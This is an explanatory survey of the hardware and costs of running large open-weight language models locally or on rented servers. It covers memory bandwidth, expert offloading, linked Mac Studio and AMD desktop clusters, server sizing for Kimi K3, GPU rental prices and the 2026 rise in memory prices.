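A computer with too little memory even for these files can leave experts on its solid-state drive and read them when needed. V4 Flash needs this on a 64 GB Mac, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 GGUF*. A fast drive reads about 7 GB/s. If all the experts came from the drive, reading the 1.8 GB per token would take a quarter of a second, which limits the speed to about 4 tokens per second. Keeping half of the experts in memory would roughly double that limit. A dense model with a file of the same size would need 12 seconds per token.

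Unsloth says its smallest R1 can run with 20 GB of RAM, but describes this as "very slow". The experts chosen for each token take up about 4 GB, so even perfectly efficient software would generate fewer than 2 tokens per second. Unsloth recommends at least 80 GB of combined VRAM and RAM.

*A Survey on Inference Optimization Techniques for Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) describes two ways to reduce the wait. A program can keep frequently used experts in faster memory, or predict which ones the next layers will need and fetch them early. The first method helps less with DeepSeek's models, because they are trained to use the experts evenly, and the second is still limited by the drive's speed.

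### gpt-oss-120b, a model made to fit

Users had to compress R1 and V4 Flash to fit them on their machines, but OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b already compressed in August 2025. The model has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and its expert weights are in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. It takes up about 63 GB, so it fits on one 80 GB processor or a laptop with 96 GB of unified memory without further loss of precision.

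Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, reports that the model runs at 40 to 60 tokens per second on a laptop with Apple's M4 Max chip, which has a memory bandwidth of 546 GB/s. If all the active parameters took 4.25 bits, the laptop would read 2.7 GB per token, and bandwidth would limit it to about 200 tokens per second. But about 1.5 billion of the active parameters lie outside the experts and take 8 or 16 bits, depending on the file. This lowers the limit to between 110 and 155 tokens per second, still well above the reported speed.

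Fixed delays for each token probably account for much of the gap. Dense 70-billion-parameter models get closer to their ceiling on the same laptop, reaching 8 to 12 tokens per second out of a possible 14, but they are far slower. gpt-oss-120b also suits an ordinary desktop with a small graphics card. With the experts in two channels of DDR5 memory, the ceiling is about 44 tokens per second.

### A dense model on ordinary processors

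In an October 2026 study, *Capacity over TFLOPS*, Yune, Majeed and Balan examined whether a clinic could run a medical model on computers it already owned, so that patient data never left the building. As a stand-in for a medical model of the same size, they used Google's Gemma 2 27B, which is dense rather than sparse. The 4-bit file takes 16.65 GB, too much for the machines' small graphics cards, so they ran it entirely on the CPU.

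| | Desktop | Mobile workstation |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | AMD Ryzen 5 5500GT | Intel Xeon E-2176M |
| Ordinary memory | 67 GB | 34 GB |
| Peak memory used | 25.0 GB | 20.4 GB |
| Time to first token | 18 s | 85 s |
| Decoding speed | 2.36 tokens/s | 0.62 tokens/s |

At these speeds, a 500-token answer takes three and a half minutes on the desktop and over 13 on the mobile workstation. Yune and colleagues therefore suggest using the model for overnight work, such as summarizing records. The desktop was slow because it had to read the whole file for every token, at about 39 GB/s, and it had 42 GB of memory to spare. They nevertheless conclude that memory capacity decides which models a clinic can run.

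A sparse model would have suited these computers better. Gemma 4 26B uses about as much memory but has only 4 billion active parameters. At the same precision, the desktop would read about 2.4 GB per token and could generate up to 16 tokens per second, fast enough for conversation.

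## 2025 to 2026: Desktop computers with large unified memory

An ordinary desktop has room for a large sparse model but reads its memory slowly, while a gaming card reads quickly but has little room. Computers with unified memory fall between the two. Their makers solder the memory chips close to the processor, where short connections allow many more wires than a memory slot does. Bandwidth depends on the number of wires and their speed:

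bandwidth = bytes per transfer × transfers per second

A desktop with two channels of DDR5-5600 moves 16 bytes at a time, 5.6 billion times per second, which gives 90 GB/s. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 moves 32 bytes at a time and reaches 256 GB/s. The M3 Ultra and M5 Ultra chips in Apple's Mac Studio, a small desktop, both move 128 bytes at a time, but owners can't add memory later, as Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* notes.

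| Machine | Most memory | Bandwidth | Prefill | Power | Ceiling for a dense model that fills the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | 26 trillion operations/s | about 200 W | 1.6 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | up to 4.6 times the M3 Ultra's speed | about 300 W | 2.3 tokens/s |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 machines | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | slower than the DGX Spark | 120 W | 2.0 tokens/s |
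| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | about 100 trillion operations/s | 140 W | 2.1 tokens/s |

The power figures for the Macs are peaks that Apple measured while running models. The figures for the other two computers are ratings for the chip alone, so the whole computer draws more.

A sparse model that uses 5% of its parameters for each token would have a ceiling 20 times as high as the one in the last column, which would be fast enough for conversation.

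### The three makers' machines in tests

Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* compares Apple's M4 Max with AMD's chip and Nvidia's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark. The M4 Max has about twice the memory bandwidth of the other two. With Gemma 4 12B, a dense model, it generated text 1.8 times as fast as the GB10 and 2.26 times as fast as AMD's chip. Its lead shrank to 1.5 and 1.6 times with gpt-oss-120b, and to 1.25 times with a Qwen model that has only 3 billion active parameters, because fixed delays take up a larger share of the time when a chip has less data to read.

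The GB10 was the fastest of the three at processing prompts for the two sparse models. Tom's Hardware gave each machine a job with 32,768 tokens of earlier context, a 2,048-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. The GB10 wrote the answer more slowly than the M4 Max but used less energy overall because it finished processing the prompt much sooner. AMD's chip used the most energy. Comparisons based on short prompts, such as Javat and Kazakov's, therefore make Macs look more efficient than they are for long documents.

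AMD and Nvidia desktops generate text at similar speeds. AIMultiple reports that in AMD's own tests, a desktop with AMD's chip generated text 4 to 14% faster than Nvidia's DGX Spark, with a 7% lead on gpt-oss-120b. Results from Tom's Hardware imply that Nvidia's chip is about 7% faster on the same model. Prompt processing speed is a better reason to choose the Spark, which processed a 2,048-token prompt at 2,444 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b.

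EXO Labs, which makes software for linking computers, combined the two machines, using the Spark for prefill and the M3 Ultra Mac Studio to write the answer. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes the experiment, which used an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and a prompt of 8,192 tokens. Prefill requires about 131 trillion operations, which take 1.3 seconds on the Spark and 5 seconds on the Mac. The Mac then writes the answer three times as fast as the Spark could. Together they were 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone, although this advantage must shrink as answers get longer.

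### Apple's October 2026 benchmarks

The M5 Ultra largely removes the need for such a pairing. Apple compared it with the M3 Ultra on two dense models, Qwen 3.8 27B at 16 bits and the 128-billion-parameter Mistral Medium 3.5 at 8 bits. The M5 Ultra produced the first token up to 4.6 times sooner, while its decoding was 1.6 times as fast.

As on Apple's M5 laptops, prefill gained more than decoding because dedicated matrix units speed up prefill, while decoding is limited by bandwidth, which rose by only 47%. Decoding sped up by somewhat more than 47%, so the increase in bandwidth can't fully explain it. The M3 Ultra probably used a smaller share of its rated bandwidth, which would fit its poor results with a sparse model in Javat and Kazakov's tests.

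How much faster the M5 Ultra is than the M3 Ultra depends on the mix of reading and writing. Suppose Qwen 3.8 27B has to read 65,536 tokens and write 1,000. The M5 Max took 112 seconds to read a prompt of that length with a model of the same size. The M5 Ultra has twice as many graphics cores, so it should need about 56 seconds, plus at least 50 seconds for writing. By Apple's ratios, the M3 Ultra would need about 260 seconds to read and 80 to write, more than three times as long in total. For a short question with a long answer, the M5 Ultra would be close to 1.6 times as fast.

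The M5 Ultra draws 50% more power than the older machine but finishes sooner. If both ran at peak power throughout this job, the M5 Ultra would use less than half as much energy.

Large memory alone does not make dense models fast. Mistral Medium 3.5 used at most 158 GB, which left more than two-thirds of a 512 GB machine's memory free. But the processor has to read about 128 GB for every token, which limits the M5 Ultra to 9 tokens per second and the M3 Ultra to 6.

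### Muse Spark Open on linked Macs

On 15 October 2026, the day Apple published these results, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an MoE model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta presents it as a model for coding and agents that people can run on M5 Ultra desktops (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Voorhees reports that Meta worked closely with Apple on this (*Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*, 2026).

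The model's weights take over 1.6 TB at 16 bits. Even the 493 GB NVFP4 version leaves too little working memory on a 512 GB machine, so the model needs at least two such machines.

The speed of such a cluster depends on how much data the Macs read for each token. *Muse Spark Open* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that the model has 62 layers and uses 8 of 256 experts in each MoE layer. Combined with the parameter totals, this gives about 799 billion parameters in the experts and 17 billion that every token uses. The experts take 449 GB at NVFP4's 4.5 bits per parameter. If the other 17 billion parameters stay at 16 bits, they add 34 GB, for a total of 483 GB, close to Apple's figure of 493 GB. For each token, the Macs would then read those 34 GB plus 14 GB of experts, or 48 GB. Spreading the 493 GB evenly over all parameters gives only 25 GB per token, which is probably too low.

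Two Macs can split the model into a pipeline, with 31 layers on each, or use tensor parallelism, which lets both read weights at the same time but requires about 124 exchanges between them per token.

Sending the 16 KB in each exchange takes under 3 microseconds at the 50 Gbit/s that Thunderbolt 5 cables deliver in practice. The delay before the data arrives is much longer, because the operating system normally copies each message and wraps it in packets, which the other computer then has to unpack. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) skips most of this and writes the data straight into the other machine's memory. Apple added it for Thunderbolt 5 in macOS 26.2. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) reports a delay of 300 microseconds without RDMA and under 50 with it.

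The following estimates count only the time for reading weights and exchanging results.

| | 2 Macs, pipeline | 2 Macs, tensor | 4 Macs, tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on each Mac | 247 GB | 247 GB | 123 GB |
| Time to read weights, per token | 40 ms | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Exchanges per token | 1 | 124 | 124 |
| Ceiling with a delay of 300 microseconds | 25 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s | 21 tokens/s |
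| Ceiling with a delay of 50 microseconds | 25 tokens/s | 38 tokens/s | 62 tokens/s |

Without RDMA, tensor parallelism would be slower than a simple pipeline, even with four machines. Apple's four Macs used RDMA to generate over 36 tokens per second at a context of 8,192 tokens, which would be impossible at the longer delay of a connection without it.

That is still well below the ceiling of 62. Each token takes 28 milliseconds, of which reading and exchanging data account for about 16. Much of the rest is probably coordination inside each Mac. Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* explains that the graphics processor does the calculations while the main processor handles communication, so the two have to synchronize at every exchange. The talk says that a setting that speeds up this synchronization is critical.

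The wiring also affects how the Macs communicate. In a full mesh, a cable connects each pair of Macs, so every message needs only one hop. A ring needs fewer cables, which frees ports for a second or third cable between neighbours, but some messages have to pass through another Mac. On a mesh, Apple's software can send small messages directly and large ones around a ring.

In May 2026, antirez predicted that tensor parallelism between two desktop computers would not be viable because their links are much slower than NVLink. The prediction was wrong because, when serving one user, the computers exchange so little data that latency matters far more than bandwidth.

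Few people could copy the two-Mac setup by December because it needs Macs with 512 GB of memory. *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio* (Tom's Hardware, 10 November) reported a wait of 13 to 15 weeks for a new Mac, so delivery would be in February 2027. Four 256 GB Macs, which Apple released in September, would also work, since each has to hold only 123 GB of weights. Buyers would have to pay for four computers instead of two, but the four-Mac setup is also faster.

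### Independent tests of linked Macs

Apple and Meta both benefit from good results, so outside tests are useful. Jeff Geerling ran the most detailed one in December 2025, using four M3 Ultra Mac Studios with a total of 1.5 TB of memory. Apple lent him the machines but had no evident say in his conclusions. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* gives the speeds with EXO Labs' program Exo, which uses remote direct memory access (RDMA).

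| Model | 1 Mac | 2 Macs | 4 Macs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, 671B | 21.1 tokens/s | 27.8 tokens/s | 32.5 tokens/s |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | does not fit | 21.6 tokens/s | 28.3 tokens/s |

These speeds make Apple's 36 tokens per second on newer chips plausible. They also show that extra Macs add little speed with a sparse model, since four machines ran DeepSeek only 1.5 times as fast as one. In Apple's demonstration with Qwen 3.6 27B, a dense model, four M3 Ultras nearly tripled the speed because each machine has more data to read between exchanges.

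The benefit of RDMA is easy to overstate. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, reports that Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and 25 with RDMA. But in Geerling's tests on two Macs, llama.cpp, which spreads whole layers over the machines and doesn't use RDMA, ran Kimi K2 Thinking at 18.5 tokens per second, and Exo with RDMA was only 17% faster. The larger advantage is that Exo got faster with four machines, whereas llama.cpp generally slowed down as Geerling added more.

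Geerling found the cluster fast but unreliable. The software was a prerelease version, and he often had to restart all four Macs after a crash. Installing a system update required clicking through menus on each one. No Thunderbolt 5 switches seemed to exist, so every Mac needed a cable to every other, and the plugs came loose too easily for many workplaces. Some of this seems to have soon improved. *Project Report* (2026), from UMFT, the medical university in Timișoara, Romania, describes a stable cluster of four Mac Studios by February, with Thunderbolt for the model's data and ordinary Ethernet for finding and checking the machines.

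Stronger quantization can remove the need for a cluster. antirez ran a 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger sibling of V4 Flash, on one 512 GB M3 Ultra. It generated 10 to 13 tokens per second and processed prompts at 150 tokens per second, so a 32,000-token document would take over three and a half minutes to process.

### AMD's four linked desktops

Several 128 GB machines working together can also hold a trillion-parameter model. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes a February demonstration of Kimi K2.5 on four Framework Desktops, small computers with the Ryzen AI Max+ 395. Their firmware lets the graphics processor use at most 96 GB, but a Linux setting raised this to 120 GB per machine, or 480 GB in total. The model file took 375 GB, which is about 3 bits per weight, although its name suggests 2.

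The machines worked as a pipeline, using llama.cpp and 5 Gbit/s Ethernet. They generated 9.45 tokens per second with a short context and 8.30 with a context of 8,192 tokens. With 32 billion active parameters at 3 bits, each token requires reading at least 12 GB, so memory bandwidth limits the speed to about 21 tokens per second. A faster network would hardly help, because data crosses it only a few times per token. The Macs reached 28.3 tokens per second with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of the same size, because their memory is faster and they read from it in parallel. They used a file of over 600 GB, which keeps more precision.

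Processing prompts is the bigger problem. The first output token took 39.7 seconds to appear with a 4,096-token prompt, 90.5 seconds with 8,192 tokens and 239.1 seconds with 16,384. These times required careful tuning. Processing 4,096 tokens at a time instead of 512 doubled prefill speed, probably because each expert had more tokens to work on at once. Without an efficient attention routine, the machines ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens.

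AMD presents the cluster as practical for prototyping and research. For interactive work, it compares poorly with a single larger machine. Geerling found that one M3 Ultra was faster than a cluster of Framework Desktops while using half the power, though the Mac costs several times as much as a single Framework Desktop.

Other software could make better use of AMD's hardware. Hellas' *thunderbolt-ibverbs* (2026) brought RDMA to the USB4 ports of two 128 GB AMD computers, with a delay of about 7 microseconds. The pair used tensor parallelism to run MiniMax-M2.7, a model too large for either computer alone. A LoRA training step on a 27-billion-parameter model took 126 seconds, compared with 1,359 seconds over Ethernet. The developer warns that this is research code, mostly written by AI, and only for machines whose owners accept the risk of crashes.

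### Long agent tasks in practice

An agent repeatedly reads a file, a web page or a program's output, writes a short command, and reads the result. The software can keep the KV cache from earlier steps so that the model only has to process new text, but over a long session the model still processes far more text than it generates. In November, Tom's Hardware tested the M5 Ultra with a benchmark that replays recorded agent sessions and consists mostly of prompt processing.

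This is why AMD's cluster would be poorly suited to running an agent. At about 100 tokens per second, reading 2,000 new tokens takes 20 seconds before the model starts writing. If the software discards the cache and must reread 16,384 tokens, the agent stops for four minutes.

Viticci (2026) reports in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review* that the M5 Ultra performs much better. The review, written for a site about Apple products, is based on four days of tests on a 256 GB machine. Agents running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next started responding sooner than on the M3 Ultra and stayed fast as the context grew, even in long sessions with many steps. Viticci made this model the default for two personal assistants in daily use. Viticci's own RTX 5090 was still somewhat faster, but its PC was much larger, hotter and noisier.

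The review doesn't show that local agents can replace the best closed ones. Viticci acknowledges that cloud models are better and often faster. For some coding work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directed the local models, which served only as helpers. This setup moves part of the work onto the user's own hardware, but it stops working if the provider cuts off access.

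## 2026: Trillion-parameter models and rented clusters

The largest Mac Studio still has 512 GB of memory, but the leading open-weight models nearly tripled in size during 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, 49 billion of them active, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. DeepSeek previewed the model in April and released the final version in August. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. In Moonshot's own tests, it came close to the best closed models of the time, scoring 88.3 on a benchmark of command-line work against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

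The French company Mistral also built a model in this class, Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral then released the weights in late October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

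### How large the files are

Hyperstack downloaded K3 and measured 1,560.94 GB (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). Some guides give about the same size, but others give 594 GB, which would mean 1.7 bits per weight, although Moonshot publishes the model in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. The smaller figure is probably the size of K2.6, since Discoverer, a supercomputing centre in Bulgaria, gives exactly 594 GB for the 4-bit version of that model.

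The model card's dimensions lead to the same total. K3 has 92 MoE layers with 896 experts each, and every expert has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 numbers:

92 × 896 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 = 2.72 trillion parameters

At 4.25 bits per parameter, the experts take 1,446 GB. Each token uses 16 experts per layer, or 49 billion parameters, so the other 55 billion active parameters must lie outside these experts. At 16 bits each, those 55 billion parameters add 111 GB, for a total of 1,557 GB.

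This also explains why some people give K3 only 50 billion active parameters. They count the chosen experts but leave out the weights that every token uses. Those weights affect speed because a server must read all 111 GB of them for each token, in addition to about 26 GB of experts, for a total of 137 GB.

For V4-Pro, the same calculation gives about 860 GB, with the experts at 4.25 bits and everything else at 8. The commonly quoted 805 GB is probably in binary gigabytes, which would make it 864 decimal GB. The table shows how much memory each model leaves free.

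| Server | Total memory | Kimi K2.6, 594 GB | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 864 GB | Kimi K3, 1,561 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s (141 GB each) | 1,128 GB | 534 GB | 264 GB | does not fit |
| 8 B200s (192 GB each) | 1,536 GB | 942 GB | 672 GB | 25 GB short |
| 8 B300s (288 GB each) | 2,304 GB | 1,710 GB | 1,440 GB | 743 GB |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | 1,662 GB | 1,392 GB | 695 GB |
| 32 H100s (80 GB each) | 2,560 GB | 1,966 GB | 1,696 GB | 999 GB |

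The recommended set-ups agree with these sums. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* suggests eight H200s or four B300s for that model. SGLang is another program for serving models, and its guide *Kimi K3* lists one server with eight B300s, two with eight H200s or B200s each, or four with eight H100s each.

Twenty-four H100s would have enough memory for K3's weights, but Hyperstack points out that for tensor parallelism the number of processors must divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its layer width of 7,168. The largest such number is 32 and the next largest is 16. The weights don't fit on 16 H100s, so tensor parallelism requires 32.

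### How many people one server can handle

K3 needs little memory for long texts because only 24 of its 93 layers keep a growing KV cache. The other 69 use linear attention, like most layers in Qwen 3.8 27B. Hyperstack's measured cache works out to 27,648 bytes per token, which matches 24 layers storing 576 16-bit numbers each. A context of a million tokens therefore takes 29 GB. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) compares the size of one linear-attention layer's fixed state to that of the cache for a few thousand tokens, so all 69 add roughly a quarter of a gigabyte per user.

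By that calculation, the 695 GB left on sixteen H200s should hold more than twenty such contexts. In practice it may hold far fewer, because the heads in K3's full-attention layers share one compressed cache, and simple tensor parallelism copies it to every processor. A user with sixteen H200s reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that the server had room for 308,608 tokens. At 27,648 bytes each, these take 8.5 GB, which is exactly what each processor had set aside. The server therefore stored the same cache sixteen times, and had room for two coding agents with 150,000 tokens each.

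Hyperstack's 32 H100s had the same problem. Its server advertised the full million-token context, but the cache had room for only 140,352 tokens.

Software can instead spread a single copy of the cache over all the processors. *Kimi K3 from day zero* (umans.ai, 2026) describes a small hosting company's trial of both approaches on sixteen B200s. The first set-up could safely run only two agent sessions and stalled with four. With the cache spread out, the same hardware had room for 22.7 million tokens, or about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each.

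Speed then becomes the limit. These are the published measurements for K3:

| Hardware | Requests at once | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB300s, vLLM | 1 | 118 | 118 |
| 8 B300s, umans.ai | 16 | 38 | 552 |
| 16 B300s, umans.ai | 64 | at least 32 | 1,163 |
| 16 B200s, Lambda | 32 | 9.3 | 298 |
| 16 H200s, user report | 1 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 16 H200s, user report | 54 | 2.7 | 147 |

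The figures are only roughly comparable, because the tests used different prompts and umans.ai's speeds per request exclude the wait for the first token, so they don't add up to the totals. Still, eight B300s clearly do better than sixteen of the older processors. Capacity for sixteen simultaneous requests could serve a team several times that size, since people spend much of their time reading and thinking. Agents are more demanding because they send the next request as soon as they get an answer.

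The H200 owner blames the low speed on the older chips, which have to convert the 4-bit weights to 16 bits before multiplying. That can't be the whole explanation, and the link between the two servers is another likely cause. Each token took 60 milliseconds, but sixteen H200s can read 137 GB in about 2 milliseconds. With two exchanges per layer, a delay of 0.3 milliseconds per exchange would account for nearly all the remaining time.

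Speculative decoding helps a single user much more than a busy server. vLLM used it to raise single-user speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second. But umans.ai found that it lowered total output by 27% with eight requests at once, because the model accepted few of the drafted tokens and checking them used capacity that other requests needed.

### Renting the hardware

Three kinds of supplier offer AI processors for rent. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai and RunPod list machines that belong to many owners, some individuals. Neoclouds such as Lambda, CoreWeave and Hyperstack mainly rent out AI processors in data centres. Large clouds such as Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's rent them out alongside other computing services. They usually charge more and may limit how many of the newest processors a new customer can get.

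Marketplaces are the cheapest way to rent a single card, but supply is limited and prices are volatile. *GPU rental prices*, an overfeed.news table of Vast.ai and RunPod offers from 14 November, lists a typical price of $1.46 an hour for a 96 GB RTX PRO 6000, which can run Qwen 3.8 27B at 16 bits. The table has only five offers for the GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark. In one week the price of the cheapest A10, an older data-centre card, fell by 71%, while the cheapest GTX 1660, an old gaming card, became twelve times as expensive.

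K3 is a poor fit for such a market unless someone offers a complete server with eight B300s or eight AMD MI355X processors. Most other set-ups need several servers in one building, connected by a fast network. Lambda asks for InfiniBand or a similar network for its two-server version, plus about 1.9 TB of shared storage. Hyperstack, however, ran K3 over ordinary Ethernet, even though it used tensor parallelism across all 32 processors.

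Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises a minimum rental of one hour and a start within about 90 seconds, although an unshared physical server takes one to three days to set up. Spot rental is cheaper, but the host can take the machine back when another customer wants it. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 H100s on these terms in July, or $2 per GPU.

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices for 28 November of $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. At those prices, K3 would cost:

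| Server for K3 | Per hour | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | $87 | $2,083 | $62,496 |
| 32 H100s | $94 | $2,266 | $67,968 |
| 16 H200s | $110 | $2,642 | $79,258 |
| 16 B200s | $152 | $3,656 | $109,670 |

The newest processors are thus the cheapest way to run K3, and the fastest of those listed here with both a measured speed and a price. Renting eight H200s to run V4-Pro would cost $1,321 a day, or $39,629 a month. The rent is the same whether the server is busy or idle, so the cost per token depends heavily on how many people use it.

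A careful buyer could pay much less than this, or more. EconoTimes does not name the index behind its prices. In October, its *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for an H100, well above what neocloud customers were paying. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, an undated snapshot, lists B300s from $3.51 an hour, a third of the November figure. Eight at that price would cost $674 a day, but the lowest offers are often for spot rentals or single processors, and eight may not be available together.

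It is also unclear whether prices are rising or falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. On 3 December, nearly 30% of the offers in Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental* (2026) were at least 20% below their usual price, but the price of the H200 had risen by 15% in the last week of November.

Setup adds little to the rental cost. Hyperstack's servers took about 32 minutes to download the weights and were ready to answer 11 minutes after the program was launched. Renting eight B300s for that time would cost about $62. Over a 100 Mbit/s home connection, the download alone would take 35 hours.

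### What a renter controls

A renter, like an owner, chooses the model, its precision and the software, and can fine-tune the weights or remove their safeguards. In either case, the model's developer sees none of the requests and can't cut off access.

The host of a rented machine can in principle read what is in its memory, including prompts and answers. On a marketplace the host may be a stranger, while a neocloud or a large cloud has a contract and a reputation to protect. Unshared servers, which Massed Compute markets as more private, keep out other customers but not the host. Recent Nvidia data-centre processors can encrypt data while they work on it, which offers some protection from the host if the host provides that mode and the renter checks that it is on. The host can also end the rental, and it knows who is paying, which matters for any rule that would require identity checks.

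A customer of a hosted service controls much less than a self-hoster. The provider picks the version and the precision, sees the text, and can filter or refuse requests. In return, the customer pays only for tokens used and needs no technical skill. Because the weights are open, the customer can move to another provider of the same model. K3's licence limits that choice somewhat because, according to Lambda, it has a special clause for companies that sell access to the model.

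CoreWeave offers an option in between. It runs K3 on at least eight GB300s reserved for one customer and manages the software itself.

### K3 on old servers and at lower precision

Some hobbyists hope to avoid renting. One user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page proposed putting K3's experts in 1.5 TB of used DDR4 memory on a server with two old AMD processors, and the rest of the model on two 32 GB V100 cards. The user expected 3 to 6 tokens per second for $6,230 to $9,150, but had not built the machine.

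The speed is more believable than the rest of the plan. The old server could read K3's experts in about 80 milliseconds per token. But the poster assumed 50 billion active parameters, and the part meant for the two cards takes 111 GB, while the plan allows only about 30 GB. At 8 bits, that part would take about 55 GB and just fit, and the server could generate at most about 7 tokens per second. The price is also doubtful, since one reply put a used 128 GB DDR4 module at about $1,800, which would bring the cost of twelve to about $21,600.

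Another reply reports measurements from a similar server running a much smaller model, a 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model generated about 15 tokens per second on the processors alone and over 30 with two RTX 3090s. K3 at its original precision requires reading about 15 times as much data per token, so the same machine, given enough memory, might manage 1 token per second without the GPUs.

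Stronger quantization would shrink K3 too. With the recipe antirez used for V4 Flash, it would take about 830 GB and fit on two 512 GB Macs. Measured speeds for such a version are hard to find, and the loss of quality could be large. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* reports that cutting that model from about 595 to 340 GB raised its perplexity by 31%, from 1.84 to 2.41. Moonshot trained K3 for 4 bits, as it did K2.6, so K3 probably has just as little precision to spare.

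Four 512 GB Macs could hold K3 as Moonshot published it. With M5 Ultra chips and fast links, reading the weights and exchanging results would take about 38 milliseconds per token, limiting the speed to 26 tokens per second. That would be faster than the sixteen rented H200s delivered for one user, if someone writes software that runs K3 well on Macs.

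## 2026: Dearer memory and the cost of a self-hosted token

Four 512 GB Mac Studios, enough to hold Kimi K3, cost at least $89,196 in late 2026. In March 2025, four of the older M3 Ultra machines with the same amount of memory cost $37,996. Apple's higher charge for memory accounts for about 90% of the difference.

### Why memory became expensive

Ordinary memory, unified memory and VRAM all consist of DRAM chips, nearly all of which come from a few manufacturers. In 2026, cloud companies building AI data centres outbid other buyers for these chips. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), an August forecast by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, puts growth in large cloud companies' capital spending at 98% for 2026. Memory and storage chips account for 47% of that spending, and TrendForce expected the share to reach 68% in 2027, partly because the chips cost more.

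Manufacturers have responded by moving their best production lines to server memory, which leaves less capacity for other kinds. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that supply for PCs may shrink in 2027 as a result. AI chips now account for most of the demand for GDDR7, the memory on Nvidia's latest gaming cards, and GDDR7 also competes with server memory for the same production lines.

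Estimates of the price increases differ widely. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives rises in contract prices of about 80%, 40% and 20% for the second, third and fourth quarters of 2026, which together would triple the price. TrendForce's forecasts were much lower. TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reports 13 to 18% for the third quarter, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports 10 to 15% for the fourth.

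Self-hosters pay retail prices. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that a 32 GB kit of DDR5, the current type of desktop memory, averaged about $675 in the United States in late November, and that the price was still rising. The table compares this with other ways to buy memory. Graphics card prices are for the whole card.

| Memory | Date | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio M3 Ultra, upgrade from 96 to 512 GB | March 2025 | $10 |
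| Mac Studio M5 Ultra, upgrade from 96 to 512 GB | October 2026 | $37 |
| DDR5 desktop kit, 32 GB | November 2026 | $21 |
| DDR4 server module, used, 128 GB (one forum user's figure) | second half of 2026 | $14 |
| Intel Arc Pro B70, 32 GB | April 2026 | $30 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | April 2026 | $93 |

Current dollar prices for new server modules and graphics cards are harder to establish. TrendForce reports that prices for server and graphics memory both rose in the fourth quarter, so the April card prices are probably out of date.

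The rise in memory prices has hurt expert offloading the most, because it relied on cheap ordinary memory. At $21 per gigabyte, the 368 GB that DeepSeek-R1's experts need at 4.5 bits would cost about $7,800, and the 1,446 GB for Kimi K3's experts would cost over $30,000. Machines with this much memory need server modules, which usually cost more per gigabyte than desktop kits.

### What a Mac Studio costs

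Apple's prices show the shortage most clearly because the company sold similar machines before and after it began. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* describes the changes. In March 2025, a 512 GB M3 Ultra cost $9,499. A year later, Apple stopped selling that version and raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000. By May 2026, only the 96 GB version was left, and in June Apple raised its price by $1,300 to $5,299.

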